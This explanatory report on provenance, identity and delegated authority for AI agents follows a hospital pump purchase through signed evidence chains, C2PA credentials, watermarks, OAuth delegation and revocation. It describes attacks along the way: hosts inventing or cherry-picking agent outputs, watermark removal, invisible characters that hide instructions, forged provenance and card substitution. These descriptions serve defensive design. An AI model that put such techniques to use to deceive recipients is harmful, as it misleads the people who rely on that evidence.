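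They also timed a complete task on the laptop. One agent found another and gave it a job, the second agent called a tool, and a small language model wrote the answer. The task took an average of 770.8 milliseconds without evidence and 813.1 with a co-signed graph, an increase of 5.5%. It took 826.2 milliseconds with a linked list, even though that requires less work than a co-signed graph. They ran only 30 tasks for each design, so differences of this size may be mostly chance.

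Timed separately, issuing the second agent's record took 11.6 milliseconds and full verification took 16.7 milliseconds, while the model took 681.3 milliseconds to write its answer. The evidence for a co-signed task took up 2,096 bytes, about a page of plain text.

In a third test, the two signers and the coordinating program ran on separate machines in three zones of Amazon's cloud. All 1,000 valid co-signed chains passed verification. Issuing the evidence took 3.651 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 5.015. The system rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key, and it stopped when the parent refused to sign.

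These cloud times exclude encrypted connections, the model's own work and any key-management service, which many companies use to keep their private keys off ordinary servers. None of the tests involved independent organisations or the public internet. If the supplier were in Germany and the translator in Japan, getting the second signature could add well over 100 milliseconds, but a model would need much longer than that to translate a long report.

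Liu and Yu also gave their verifier 27,000 altered chains, and it rejected every one. The alterations came from a fixed list of attack types, such as removing a middle record or moving a record to another chain. This is good evidence that the code performs the intended checks, but it doesn't show that the verifier would catch attacks that aren't on the list.

### What the design assumes

Liu and Yu assume that the language model and the network may both be hostile. The hospital still has to trust several other parts of the system:

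| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The deployer's runtime signs exactly what the agent releases | A valid signature may cover a quotation that the agent never wrote |
| Private keys stay secret | A thief can sign as the company, with the results described above |
| The registry of keys admits only legitimate companies | An impostor who registers its own key looks like any other supplier |
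| The hospital's software performs every check | It may accept invalid evidence, such as an expired record |
| The hash function and signature scheme are sound | An attacker may be able to forge records without stealing a key |

The registry assumption is the hardest to meet for a hospital that wants bids from companies it has never dealt with. In the prototype, each recipient keeps its own list of approved keys. Liu and Yu state that the design does not protect an open system in which attackers can register themselves. Recipients also revoke keys locally, so a hospital that learns of a stolen key has no built-in way to warn others.

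### How strong the signatures are

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results against 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used signature scheme. Antipov (2026) describes the first in a Russian news report, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. Two AI agents repeated an attack that another group had carried out in September, forging a signature with the equivalent of 391 years of work by one processor core, down from 1,380. The attack requires about four billion requests to the signing service and does not work against a service that hashes each message itself. The second result would reduce the work of breaking each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30 after extensive preparation, but this is a theoretical estimate and nobody has implemented the method. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper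 to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. NIST has long disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit keys.

Liu and Yu use Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme with 256-bit keys, which the RSA results do not affect. But confidence in current schemes fell in early December, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptographic systems now in use, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, another elliptic-curve standard (Mowshowitz, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, 2026). A large quantum computer would break both RSA and Ed25519, and a US executive order sets a 2031 deadline for high-value systems to adopt signatures designed to resist one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic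 weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, one of the proposed replacements. A quotation needs a secure signature for only a few weeks, but a laboratory report may need one for years, so the companies should be able to replace the scheme. Liu and Yu's design allows this because their security argument does not depend on Ed25519.

### When the host itself may lie

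A software firm that runs a small supplier's agent and holds its keys could raise the price in the supplier's quotation and sign it, to help a competitor win the order. The signature would be valid, because Liu and Yu's design depends on the firm running the agent honestly.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the host, the company whose machines run the agent, is fully malicious and may swap the model, alter the inputs, or invent or suppress outputs. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. They also point out that many earlier identity schemes for agents attach credentials to a service on the assumption that the host is honest.

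The VET framework starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's components and the kind of proof a recipient should demand for each. Many agents get their answers from a model provider over the internet, and the host runs only the code that connects the calls. For these agents, much of the problem is proving what the provider received and returned.

An ordinary encrypted web connection does not produce such proof, because both ends share the keys that protect it and the host could write a false transcript that looks genuine. A Web Proof adds a notary, which typically holds a share of the host's keys during the connection so that the host can't invent the provider's replies. The notary certifies the transcript, and the host can reveal the model's answer while hiding secrets such as its password for the service. Grigor and colleagues found that this usually takes less than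 three times as long as a direct call.

Public data such as price feeds is often fetched with a method that needs fewer resources. A small program fetches the data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's operator, and attests to what it received. One trading agent combines the two methods and produces a proof for each decision.

A Web Proof could show the supplier that the price in its quotation came from the model it had chosen, with the instructions it had approved, provided that the model's provider actually ran that model. The proof does not verify this condition, since Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified. The supplier has more reason to want the proof than the hospital does, because the hospital mainly needs to know that the supplier will honour the price.

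The host also controls what it sends and when. It could run the pricing agent ten times, discard nine answers and deliver the highest price with a genuine proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET can't force a host to deliver an output, and they leave protection against this kind of selection to future work.

### Logs that reveal tampering

The hospital may also want to know how the translator's agent produced its text, for example which glossary it used and whether a tool returned an error. A log of these steps, often called a trace, is useful in a dispute only if the company can't quietly edit it.

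In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works related to tracing what agents do and found few reports of logs that reveal tampering or carry independent attestation. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that keep such logs. They also warn that a log can show that a tool's output influenced a decision without showing that the output justified it. For example, a translator's agent may consult a glossary and still choose the wrong word for "flow rate".

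A linked list can make a log tamper-evident. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing entry 40 also changes every later hash. But the translation company holds its own key, so it could rewrite entry 40 and everything after it, then sign the new version. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold an earlier hash. If the company sends the hospital the hash of its latest log entry with each translation, rewriting that entry or any before it would produce a hash that differs from the hospital's copy.

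## Content credentials for images, documents and text

The hospital can check Liu and Yu's records only if its software supports their format. Ordinary files already have a shared format. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for signed records of a file's origin and edits. These records are technically called manifests, but the public name is content credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in October 2023 Leica sold the first consumer camera that attaches manifests to its photographs, and Adobe's programs and some image generators now do the same.

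### The parts of a manifest

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes three main parts:

- Assertions are separate statements about the file, such as which program made it, when, and what edits followed.
- The claim lists the assertions and contains a hash of each one.
- The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

One assertion must contain a hash of the file's content, called the hard binding. If someone changes a figure in the PDF, the file no longer matches this hash. Updating the hash changes the assertion, which then no longer matches the claim. Updating the claim invalidates the signature.

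The manifest is usually stored inside the file, but can also be a separate file or an entry in an online database. A program called a validator verifies the manifest's signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers, and compares the file with the hard binding.

### A manifest for the pump report

If the laboratory signed its German PDF with C2PA software, the translation company's agent could attach a manifest like this to the English version. Real manifests are binary and have longer field names, and the model is invented.

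```
actions:
  - action: c2pa.opened
    ingredient: German report
  - action: c2pa.edited
    when: 2026-11-16T09:20:00Z
    softwareAgent: Translation agent 4.1
    digitalSourceType: compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
    relatedAssertion: ai-disclosure
ingredient:
  title: German report
  relationship: parentOf
  activeManifest: (hash of the laboratory's manifest)
ai-disclosure:
  modelType: c2pa.types.model.onnx
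  modelName: Polyglot-L
  modelIdentifier: pkg:generic/polyglot-l@4.0
  humanOversightLevel: fully_autonomous
hard binding: (SHA-256 hash of the English PDF)
```

`digitalSourceType` is the main field for declaring that AI was involved. The value here is for an existing work that a model has corrected or enhanced, which is the closest fit for a translation. The value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` is for content that a model made without an existing work as its main input.

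The AI-disclosure assertion describes the model, but only the model type is mandatory. Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto*, a file that defines these fields for programmers, lists software formats such as ONNX as examples of model types. A manifest can therefore comply with the standard without naming the model.

Even if the manifest names a model, the name is only the signer's statement. The translation company could run a cheap model and enter the name of an expensive one, and the manifest would still pass every check. Verifying which model ran takes other methods, such as hardware attestation, which a later section covers.

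The ingredient record links the translation to its source. The English PDF includes the laboratory's manifest, so the hospital can verify the laboratory's signature. But that manifest contains only a hash of the German report, so the hospital needs the German PDF itself to check the hash or the translation. The company could also list its glossary and its instructions to the model as ingredients with the relationship `inputTo`, though C2PA warns that prompts can contain sensitive data.

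If the laboratory never signed its report, the translator can still list the report as an ingredient. The validator records that the ingredient's provenance is unknown but does not treat this as a failure. A hospital that requires the laboratory's signature has to program that rule into its own agent.

### Whose signature counts

The signature on a manifest may belong to the software's maker rather than to the company that used the software. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an extra assertion in which a person or organisation proves control of a digital identity and states their role in making the file. Without this assertion, the hospital might learn only which translation program produced the report.

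In 2025, C2PA started a conformance programme to decide which products and certificate issuers go on its trust list. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates have security levels that reflect how well a product protects the signing process. For example, the hospital could require a high-level certificate before accepting the laboratory's report. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) criticises the programme for relying largely on what companies report about their own products, without examining source code.

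The level matters because the owner of a device can often interfere with it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the Microsoft study, concludes that conventional offline devices can't produce high-confidence credentials. On most PCs, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an altered program from using the key. Phones are easier to secure, because Android and iOS can protect a program from the phone's owner and report whether someone has modified it.

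Microsoft trusts cloud services more, partly because their administrators have a reason to run them properly. A translation company that runs its agent on its own server can, like the PC owner, sign whatever assertions it likes, and its incentive to be honest depends on how much it values its reputation.

### A camera that signed an AI image

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes. Horshack converted the picture to Nikon's raw image format, then used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one. The camera signed the result as its own photograph. The signing software accepted an image that had not come from the sensor, so Horshack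 did not need to break the cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service and announced in September that it would invalidate the certificates. But common validators did not check for revocation by default, so they still accepted Horshack's image. They correctly rejected it when Horshack forced them to check. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. In 2026, they found that an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid and another validator reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

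C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer published lists of revoked certificates, which anyone can download without revealing which certificate they are checking, but the standard forbids them. A purchasing agent can at least turn on the optional check with the issuer.

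Other problems are harder for the hospital to fix:

- A timestamp from an outside service protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can remove it and attach another without breaking the signature, which could make an old test report look recent. The laboratory can reduce this risk by putting the date in a signed assertion.
- Signers can exclude parts of a file from the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes location data, and the researchers changed a photograph's location without the validator noticing.
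- Credentials can expire. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they write that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. For the hospital, a valid manifest is better evidence than an unsigned PDF, but it is not enough on its own to justify a large payment.

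### Finding a manifest after someone removes it

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads to websites strip manifests from files. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal. The hospital can therefore infer little from a missing manifest about whether a file is genuine.

An invisible watermark can help recover it. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels, that software can read even after the metadata is gone. Recovery works like this:

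1. The image generator creates a manifest and stores a copy in a database.
2. It embeds an identifier for that entry in the pixels.
3. Someone strips the manifest from the image.
4. The validator reads the identifier from the pixels and retrieves the stored manifest.
5. It verifies the manifest's signature and compares the image with the hash inside.

If someone also compressed or cropped the image, the watermark may survive, but the hash will not match. The hospital then knows which manifest probably belongs to the image, but not what else has changed.

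Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta, embeds 256 bits in an image. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) counts the watermark as present if at least 192 of those bits (75%) are correct. If the bits read from an unmarked image were random, the chance of that many matches would be far below one in a trillion. Deliberate removal is a bigger problem than false alarms. The paper cites a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. It also cites attacks that copy a watermark from one image onto another.

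### Sixty combinations

The Microsoft study also considers fingerprints, which are hashes designed to stay the same after small edits. A service stores the fingerprints of known images and looks for matches, without marking the images. But different images can have the same fingerprint, so the study recommends that a person review possible matches.

To find out how best to combine the methods, Microsoft's researchers listed every result a validator might get: three for the manifest, five for the watermark and five for the fingerprint. Of the 75 combinations on paper, they identified 60 that could occur, given known attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file and its signed history were unchanged, and these fell under the first two rows of this table:

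| What the validator finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash differs | Low, because the content has changed |
| Only a matching fingerprint | Lower still, and useful mainly to investigators |
| None of these | No conclusion about origin |

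The combinations are not equally likely, so this does not mean that validation works a third of the time. The researchers expect most files to end up in the last row until C2PA is more widespread. They also assumed that a secure cloud service had created and signed the content, and that databases linked all three methods. They concentrate on images, audio and video, and note that robust watermarks are lacking for purely black-and-white images, a category that includes many scanned test reports.

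### Making real files look fake

A reversal attack makes authentic content appear synthetic, or synthetic content appear authentic. In one of Microsoft's examples, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The tool signs a manifest that accurately records the use of AI. If a website reduces this record to an "AI-generated" label, people dismiss a real photograph.

A competitor could do the same to the pump report by having an AI tool reword one harmless sentence and sending the result to the hospital. If the hospital's agent rejects anything with an AI label, it would reject the laboratory's genuine findings. The agent should instead check what changed. C2PA lets a signer record which region an edit affected, such as paragraphs 3 to 5 of a section in a PDF, and the agent could compare the rest with the original.

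Conversely, an attacker can take an AI-generated image, remove its manifest and watermark, and use a stolen certificate to sign a new manifest that describes it as a photograph. A validator can catch this if someone has reported the theft and the validator's trust list is up to date.

Nemecek and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to remove the watermark. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, added Pixel Seal watermarks, and signed them with manifests that described a routine edit in a photo program and omitted the source type. Each image then had a valid signature on a misleading history and a watermark that identified it as AI-generated. Software that checked only the signature would miss the contradiction. Checking the manifest and watermark together classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed images, cropped images and simulated screenshots.

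The test favoured the joint check because nobody tried to remove the watermarks. The researchers also signed with their own certificate, which a validator using C2PA's trust list would not have trusted. Still, their result shows that even with better certificates, a validator can't detect that a signer has left out a relevant fact unless it has other evidence.

### Why text is hardest

A PDF or Word document has room for a manifest, but plain text is only a sequence of characters. C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, implements version 2.4's three methods for text. Web pages can carry a manifest in their HTML, and structured text, such as program code, can carry one in a comment. For other text, the library converts each byte of the manifest to one of 256 invisible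 characters called variation selectors, which normally change the appearance of the character before them.

The invisible characters can survive copying and pasting, but most take up four bytes in the usual text encoding, so a 2,000-byte manifest adds almost 8,000 bytes to a message that may be only a few lines long. Security filters may also remove the characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions. If someone copies only one paragraph, the copy may not include the manifest, and even if it does, the manifest's hash will not match the shorter text.

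*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, objects that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. C2PA itself reserves the method for cases where no other way of embedding is feasible, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library. Two agents that exchange messages directly can more simply send a signed record alongside the text, as in the previous section.

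Watermarks work differently in text because there are no pixels to adjust. In a simple design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two new halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Human text uses favoured words about 50% of the time. If marked text uses them 70% of the time, a test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% would catch over 99% of marked 200-word texts but only about 11% of marked 20-word texts.

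Rewriting the text with a model that doesn't watermark its output replaces many of the favoured words and weakens the signal. A watermark of this kind also can't protect the most important parts of a quotation. The digits of a bank account number are fixed, so the watermark can't influence them, and an attacker can change them without disturbing it.

### Labelling laws

Legal deadlines are one reason for the interest in marking text. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date, and providers of older systems had until 2 December. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and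 labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced voluntary guidance on how to comply. Constable and Hadley reported in January that Microsoft would argue for exempting plain text from enforcement.

California's AI Transparency Act takes effect in stages, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* set out as they stood in January 2026:

| Date | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in AI-made content and offer a free-standing tool to detect it |
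| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and, where feasible, keep it |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture |

The platform rule could reduce how often platforms strip manifests. But the researchers warn that it may also lead platforms to display ordinary, unsigned photo metadata that anyone can edit. California also requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, and the researchers doubt that current methods can achieve this against skilled attackers.

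The hospital will receive more marked files because of these laws, but a mark that only identifies content as AI-made is no more useful to it than a flag from an AI-text detector. A credential that also names the laboratory or translator is more useful, but the EU's marking rule does not require one.

### When an agent combines several sources

Suppose the supplier's agent condenses the pump report, a maintenance manual and a review from another hospital into one page. As with the translation, the sources' signatures don't cover the new page. The agent's deployer can sign a manifest that lists each source as an `inputTo` ingredient and includes that source's manifest. The hospital can then verify who signed the sources and which files the deployer claims to have used.

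The hospital still can't verify how the agent used its sources. The laboratory may have found that the pumps stay within 5% at room temperature but drift further in the cold, and the agent's summary may mention only the 5% figure. The agent may also have given the model a source that had no effect on the answer, or left an unfavourable source off the list. C2PA can record which region of a source is relevant and which paragraphs of the output an edit affected, so the hospital would know where to look, but these details are also statements by the deployer.

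A file that is edited many times can accumulate a long chain of manifests, and C2PA allows software to prune or summarise a branch of it. The software can replace the branch with an ingredient record that keeps only a source type, such as "made by a model". If it prunes the laboratory's branch, the hospital loses the laboratory's signature and has to rely on the supplier's claim about where the figures came from.

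The hospital should therefore ask for the signed originals along with any summary. Its agent can read German, so it can check the 5% figure in the laboratory's own report and look for conditions the summary left out. This takes another model call and some reading time, which is little compared with the price of 200 pumps.

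## Agent identity and delegated authority

The hospital can verify the signature on a quotation and still not know whether the signer works for the supplier or is allowed to offer that price. A credential can settle these questions by tying the signer's key to an identity, a grant of authority, or both.

### What an identifier refers to

"The supplier's agent" could mean several things, and the hospital has a different use for each:

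| What the identifier names | In the pump purchase | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A running instance | The session that negotiated this price | Trace or block one agent that misbehaves |
| A software build | Version 2.3 of the sales agent | Avoid a version with a known flaw |
| The deployer | The software firm that runs the agent | Find out who controls the signing key |
| The principal | The pump supplier | Hold someone to the price |

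*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that existing login standards don't always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. The difference matters more for agents because one agent can create another partway through a task. If the supplier's agent starts a second agent to work out delivery dates, the two might run the same software with different permissions.

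*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes IDs for instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, with linked information that other parties can look up. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already called such information an "agent card". It also considered a weaker identifier that shows only that some agent took part. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets merchants and banks see at least that an agent is involved.

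An instance ID is most useful after something goes wrong. If one session of the supplier's agent starts offering absurd discounts, the supplier can stop that session and leave the others running. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists such targeted action among the benefits of IDs, along with help in investigating incidents. But it warns that attackers could steal IDs, or use them to single out particular agents and the people they serve.

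An identifier also has to mean something to the recipient. "Purchasing-agent-7" may be unique inside the hospital but mean nothing to a supplier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls such a name a local identifier and distinguishes it from a global one, which anyone on the internet can use. It suggests mapping each global identifier to a local one, so that the agent's home organisation can confirm that the agent exists.

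### Identities for services and companies

Inside a company, software services already prove their identity to each other. SPIFFE, a common framework, gives each service a name such as `spiffe://hospital.example/purchasing-agent`. Its companion program, SPIRE, examines a service as it starts, for example by checking which program the server is running, and issues it a short-lived certificate for that name. The hospital's payment system can therefore recognise the purchasing agent without a stored password. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) goes further and ties short-lived agent identities to signed claims about the agent's code and model.

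Each SPIFFE name belongs to a trust domain, usually one organisation, which issues and renews its own certificates. The supplier has no reason to accept a certificate from the hospital's domain unless the two organisations have agreed on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE that is extending this kind of identity to services that work across several systems.

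*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a method for parties on the open web that have not dealt with each other before. The supplier's deployer publishes a public key at a fixed address on its website. Its agent signs each web request with the private key and includes the website's address. The hospital's server uses that address to fetch the public key, checks the signature, and rejects expired requests.

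A valid signature shows that whoever controls that website's key made the request. If the supplier rents its agent from a software firm, the key may belong to the firm, in which case the hospital learns nothing about the supplier. The signature also protects only the parts of the request it covers. According to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, the draft requires the signature to cover the address of the receiving site or page, so the supplier still needs a separate signature on the quotation. The guide stresses that a signature does not grant permission, so a site must still decide what each verified caller may do.

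Other proposals identify the organisation behind an agent. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company, overseen by a foundation called GLEIF. Its verifiable version is a signed credential that the company can present electronically. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that recommends this kind of organisational identity for payments by agents. With this credential, the hospital in the pump order would know which registered company is responsible for the price.

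A company can create a decentralised identifier (DID) without relying on one central registry. It controls the DID with a private key, and a linked document lists the matching public key. But a fraudster can also create a DID, and a valid signature shows only that the signer used the DID's private key. The hospital still needs an issuer it trusts to state that the DID belongs to a real pump manufacturer. That statement is a verifiable credential, for which the web standards body W3C has defined a common format.

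KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) combines DIDs and verifiable credentials to express who an agent is and what it may do. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes demonstrations in which agents made purchases for consumers and merchants could verify the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission. Companies can start at the lowest of the framework's three levels with their existing login systems.

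### OAuth and the missing chain

OAuth is the usual way to give software limited access to an account. If a hospital buyer wants a scheduling program to read their calendar, the calendar provider asks the buyer for consent and gives the program a token with a scope, such as "read events". The program never receives the buyer's password. OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth, also gives the program the buyer's identity.

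OAuth suits an agent that uses one service for one person. But *AI Identity* points out that OAuth assumes the person is there to give consent and the program connects directly to the service. If the agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, no production-ready standard lets every service in the chain trace the authority back to the person. Companies often work around this by letting agents reuse a person's token or giving them a broad, permanent key.

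Both workarounds remove accountability. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that an API key, a secret string that unlocks a service, does not prove identity, because anyone who copies it can use it. Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which also work for whoever holds them. An extension called DPoP requires the sender to prove that it also has a private key, so a stolen token alone is useless.

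*AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, identifies two further gaps in OAuth. A token doesn't record the delegations that led to it, and its holder can't create a narrower version to pass on. The protocol would keep OAuth for connecting a program to a service but add a separate, verifiable chain of delegation.

### Following the pump order

So far, the hospital has been the party deciding whom to trust. When it places the order, the supplier has to decide whether the hospital's agent may really spend the money. At €2,400 each, 200 pumps cost €480,000. The hospital's finance department issues its purchasing agent this credential, shown here in simplified form:

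```
issuer: hospital finance department
holder: (public key of the purchasing agent)
may: order infusion pumps and arrange their delivery
limit: EUR 500,000 in total
valid: 2026-12-07 to 2026-12-31
may delegate: yes
signature: (finance department's signature)
```

The purchasing agent's runtime signs the order together with a nonce from the supplier and attaches the credential. Anyone who intercepts the credential can read it but can't use it without the private key.

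The supplier's agent then verifies the finance department's signature and confirms that the key in the credential signed the order. Next it checks the order against each field of the scope: the goods are infusion pumps, the price is below the limit, and the date is in range. An order for an X-ray machine would fail this check even though every signature would be valid.

The purchasing agent also needs a freight broker to arrange delivery, so it signs a second credential that allows the broker's agent to book transport for this order, up to €4,000, until 11 December. Forwarding only its own credential wouldn't work, because the broker's agent doesn't have the matching key and shouldn't be able to order pumps. The broker's agent presents both credentials to a trucking company.

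Write *A*₁ for the set of actions that the first credential allows and *A*₂ for the second. The trucking company should accept the chain only if

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁,

which means that the purchasing agent has not given away any power it lacks. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, makes this check mandatory at every step, along with validation of the entire chain. NIST mentions a similar effort called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation from one agent to the next and narrow it on the way.

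Checking each credential this way doesn't enforce a total budget. Suppose the purchasing agent also authorises an installation firm to spend €20,000. Each amount is below the €500,000 budget, but the pumps, transport and installation together cost €504,000. The trucking company can't detect this, because it sees only its own part. The hospital needs a central ledger that reserves money each time its agent delegates, or a bank that enforces the total.

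Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, opposes the bans on agent delegation that some security teams would prefer. Under a ban, the purchasing agent in the pump order could still forward the broker's requests under its own name. The trucking company's records would then show only the hospital's agent, and the hospital would have trouble finding out who booked the wrong truck. Giving the broker a narrow credential would limit what it can do and identify it.

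The hospital could also require a buyer to approve every delegation, but NIST warns that people who get too many such requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. The hospital could instead let the €4,000 transport booking go through automatically and require a person to approve a change to the supplier's bank account.

### Taking authority back

The broker's credential expires automatically on 11 December. Withdrawing it earlier is harder, because the trucking company has to find out that it has been withdrawn. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two ways to do this.

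An agent can check with a revocation service before accepting a token. This shows the token's current status, but adds a network request to each transaction and depends on the service being online. Alternatively, the issuer can make tokens expire after about five minutes and refuse to renew them after revocation. Agents then have to renew their tokens every few minutes, and a revoked agent can keep working until its current token expires.

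Delegation can lengthen that delay. If each agent can issue a new five-minute token just before its own expires, a chain of three agents might take almost 15 minutes to lose its authority. Issuers can avoid this by never letting a token outlast the one above it, which keeps the maximum delay at five minutes.

In another design, the parent agent regularly sends signed proofs that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the credentials of the agents below it expire. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits this idea to a scheme called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which limits how long agents can act after revocation, provided its assumptions about timing and keys hold.

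The hospital must also decide exactly what to revoke. Suppose its purchasing and maintenance agents have both authorised the broker's agent to book deliveries, and the broker's agent has passed some of the work to a courier's agent at another company. If the purchasing agent then withdraws its permission because the pump order has changed, the broker's agent should keep the authority it has from the maintenance agent.

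Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat this as a problem about graphs. Each agent is a point, each delegation is an arrow, and an agent has authority if an unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents with such a path in graph *G*. Withdrawing one delegation *e* should remove exactly

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

the agents whose every path ran through *e*. Two common shortcuts get this wrong. Revoking everyone below the withdrawn arrow cuts off the broker and the courier, although both still have a path through the maintenance agent. Revoking only agents in the hospital's own systems can have the opposite fault: if the purchasing agent had been the broker's only source of authority, the courier at the other company would wrongly keep its permission.

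Evaluating withdrawals separately can also fail. If the purchasing agent and the maintenance agent both withdraw, neither withdrawal removes anyone on its own, because the other path appears to survive. A system that combines these results will revoke no one. The system has to remove both arrows before recalculating.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of the 25 contained a shared agent, meaning one with more than one parent. In all 320 cases where the simple cascade revoked a shared agent's authority when it shouldn't have, their method preserved it. The researchers chose the workflows, so these figures don't show how often companies will have this problem. VERA also relies on other software to deliver the revocation notice, so a trucking company that hasn't received the notice will still accept the old credential.

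Even a perfect revocation notice can come too late. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking every agent in a chain does not necessarily stop a message or reservation that has already left the chain. If the truck is already on its way to the factory, the hospital has to cancel the booking under the trucking company's terms, which may cost money.

### A genuine service with an altered card

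Before any of this, the hospital's agent has to find out what a supplier's agent can do. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, provides this information through Agent Cards. A card is a JSON file, usually at a standard address on the company's website, that lists the agent's name, skills, web address and accepted login methods. Eight of its 14 top-level fields are mandatory, but the field for signatures is optional.

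*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that A2A offers this assurance only where agents choose to sign their cards. The protocol also leaves the legal relationship between the two organisations to other arrangements. The hospital therefore can't tell from a signed card whether a quotation binds the supplier.

Red Hat, a software company, develops Rossoctl, a program that manages agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Rossoctl uses SPIFFE to check that a card comes from the agent it describes. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains that an attacker who breaks into the place where the company stores its cards can still replace one before the agent loads it. The agent is genuine, so it passes the identity check even though it presents the attacker's card. The false card could send the hospital's orders to another address.

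The remedy is to sign the card when the company's build system creates it. Red Hat uses Sigstore, a free signing service, in these steps:

1. The build system proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority.
2. The authority issues a certificate for a new key, valid for only a few minutes.
3. The build system signs the card, along with the exact version of the source code that produced it.
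4. It enters the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. It throws away the private key.

Rossoctl later checks the signature, the log entry, and whether the expected build system signed the card. No one can steal the signing key afterwards because it no longer exists. The SPIFFE check is still needed because a signature from the build system doesn't show which service is presenting the card.

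Rossoctl accepts cards with no Sigstore signature, even after a company turns on enforcement, to avoid breaking older agents. An attacker who can replace a signed card could therefore easily bypass the new check by substituting an unsigned one. A company could close this gap by recording which agents have presented signed cards and refusing unsigned ones from them.

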